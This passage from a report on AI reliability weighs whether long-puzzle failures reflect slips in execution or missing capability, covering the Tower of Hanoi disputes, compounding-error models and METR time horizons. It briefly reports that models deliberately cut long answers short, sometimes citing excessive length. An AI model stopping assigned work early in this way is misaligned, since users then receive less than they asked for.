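Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that the failures of advanced AI systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In the most heated objection, critics argued that small models make systematic errors because they lack ability, so these errors reveal little about what a highly capable system would pursue. One of the researchers replied that measured trends have predicted the behaviour of larger models better than thought experiments have. The criticism is fair about goals, but it doesn't affect this report's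 use of the measure to estimate how many failures a rerun could fix.

### The dispute over long puzzles

The best-known studies using puzzles of adjustable size led to opposite conclusions about whether the limit is one of reliability or capability, even though such puzzles seem a good way to settle the question because researchers can check every move.

Dziri and colleagues tested multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and the problem of choosing non-adjacent numbers that Raju and Netrapalli later used. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. To see whether training would help, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the examples included all the steps. Continuing the training long after progress had stopped,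 which cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them, made no difference.

They concluded that the models had learned to match pieces of calculations they had seen, rather than learning the procedure. The pattern supports this claim about capability for GPT-3, because a model that knew the procedure but made occasional slips would not fail so completely just beyond its training range.

Dziri and colleagues also offered a proof that such errors must grow. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong intermediate result leads back to the right one with probability at most c, the chance of being right after many steps falls towards a level no higher than

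c / (c + ε)

This is the same limit as in the two-state model of recovery. The proof assumes that recovery happens only by coincidence, so c is tiny. A model that rereads its work and repairs a step has a much larger c, so the proof doesn't support the claim that writing one token at a time limits every model that works this way.

Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a similar collapse in reasoning models. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles:

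- the Tower of Hanoi
- Checkers Jumping
- Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the easiest versions of the puzzles. Reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping didn't help.

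Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the design of the test. The study had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which is impossible. Writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Models also cut long answers short on purpose, sometimes stating that this was to avoid excessive length. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models were right nearly every time, though there were few trials.

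Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Accuracy had collapsed at seven or eight disks, when the models were still far below the token limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so neither running out of tokens nor stopping early to save them can explain that error.

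Another experiment tested whether random sampling caused the failures. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disk puzzle. With sampling, it solved the puzzle 18.2% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed only at nine disks. Random sampling therefore did not spoil an otherwise correct solution. However, the temperature-zero result rests on little evidence, because the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs give practically the same output.

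### Failures of execution and failures of planning

The steepness of the collapse is not good evidence of a missing ability, because ordinary slips would also make accuracy fall sharply as disks are added. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the length of the solution, so adding one roughly squares the chance of success if every move carries the same risk of error. A model that solved eight disks 90% of the time would solve nine 81% of the time, ten 66%, eleven 43%, twelve 18% and thirteen 3%. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of puzzle and models up to GPT-5 Pro, uses this calculation.

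But a constant risk doesn't fit Shojaee and colleagues' results either. A constant error rate that put the first error around move 40 would also spoil roughly half of all 31-move solutions, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move puzzle almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. The risk per move evidently rose with the size of the puzzle, as it does in Raju and Netrapalli's threshold model, where small errors do no harm until they add up.

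That makes execution the likelier weakness in the Tower of Hanoi. The models could write a program that solves the puzzle, and supplying the method didn't help, as one would expect if they already knew it. Each single move was within reach of even GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model, which completed the 20-disk puzzle when the software asked it for one move at a time and took a vote on the answers. Pushkin and Abbé asked for both the move and the resulting position, to distinguish choosing a wrong move from miscopying the position, the typical error in Checkers Jumping.

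River Crossing is harder to explain this way. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 moves, and Claude typically broke a rule after about four, though it can make 100 correct moves elsewhere. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models had seen few examples. This is closer to what Dziri and colleagues found outside GPT-3's training range, and more attempts would probably not have helped much.

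Both sides accept that models in 2025 knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out for long without a program. Shojaee and colleagues count following a procedure as part of reasoning, and argue that a model that can't do it will also struggle to coordinate tools. Lawsen wants tests to "distinguish reasoning from typing". For a user, the answer depends on whether a program can do the work. If it can, a model that can write the program has the necessary ability. Reading a long contract clause by clause can't be handed to a program in this way, so weak execution there is a serious limit, whether it is called one of reliability or of capability.

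Newer models do better on one of the puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on Blocks World and found that it performed well even on a disguised version, which makes simple recall unlikely. Its chains of thought listed which blocks had to be moved before others, and their length grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The shrinking effort that Shojaee and colleagues observed was therefore not a permanent feature of reasoning models, although the two studies used different versions of the puzzle.

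### Three expectations about future models

LeCun, like Dziri and colleagues, attributes these errors to the architecture, specifically to generating one token at a time. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gives a version of this view that distinguishes two problems. In some tasks, the number of possible paths grows very rapidly with length. Small uncertainties in each decision also accumulate, even when there is only one path to follow, so better search or a larger model won't be enough.

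*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes planning failures to how agents choose their steps. An agent that always takes the step that looks best immediately tends to make a short-sighted choice early and rarely recovers. When the software around the model compared whole courses of action in advance, agents stayed on a correct path longer and could recover no matter when the first error occurred. This suggests a fault in how that software uses the model, which is easier to change than the model's architecture.

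The length of task that models can complete has not levelled off, although it should if the architecture is at fault and has not been replaced. The horizons METR measures rose from about an hour in early 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on models that still write one token at a time. Those agents get error messages and test results as they work, so their horizons don't show how far a model could go unaided. The milder claim, that errors build up where nothing corrects them, has much better support. Willette and colleagues found in 2026 that openly downloadable models with reasoning turned off still lost most of their accuracy on very long lists.

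Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from accuracy, so a model can become more accurate without becoming more reliable. They predict that developers will have to measure reliability and train for it separately. The clearest 2026 evidence that the two can change independently comes from GPT-6.2 Astra. On easy questions, more reasoning effort raised its pass^4 but left its pass@4 unchanged. The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is weaker, partly because a model that fails consistently also scores well on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure.

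METR expects reliability to improve along with capability, so that the horizons at different success rates all grow while the ratio between them stays roughly constant. The nearly unchanging shape of Hamilton's curves supports this. METR's own estimates of the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons rose from about four to about 14, which suggests otherwise, but those estimates are noisy.

If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed constant, models would reach 80% reliability on a task a fixed time after reaching 50%. With a ratio of five and both horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little over eight months. With a ratio of 14, it would be nearly 14 months. By then, models would also be completing longer tasks half the time. Users would therefore see little improvement in reliability if they always gave the newest model the hardest work it could manage, but a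 great deal if they kept giving it the same work.

Results from 2026 fit this pattern reasonably well. The best models now answer most easy questions correctly on every run and in every version. In financial auditing, which is much closer to the limit of what models can do, even the best model completed many tasks on only some of its tries.
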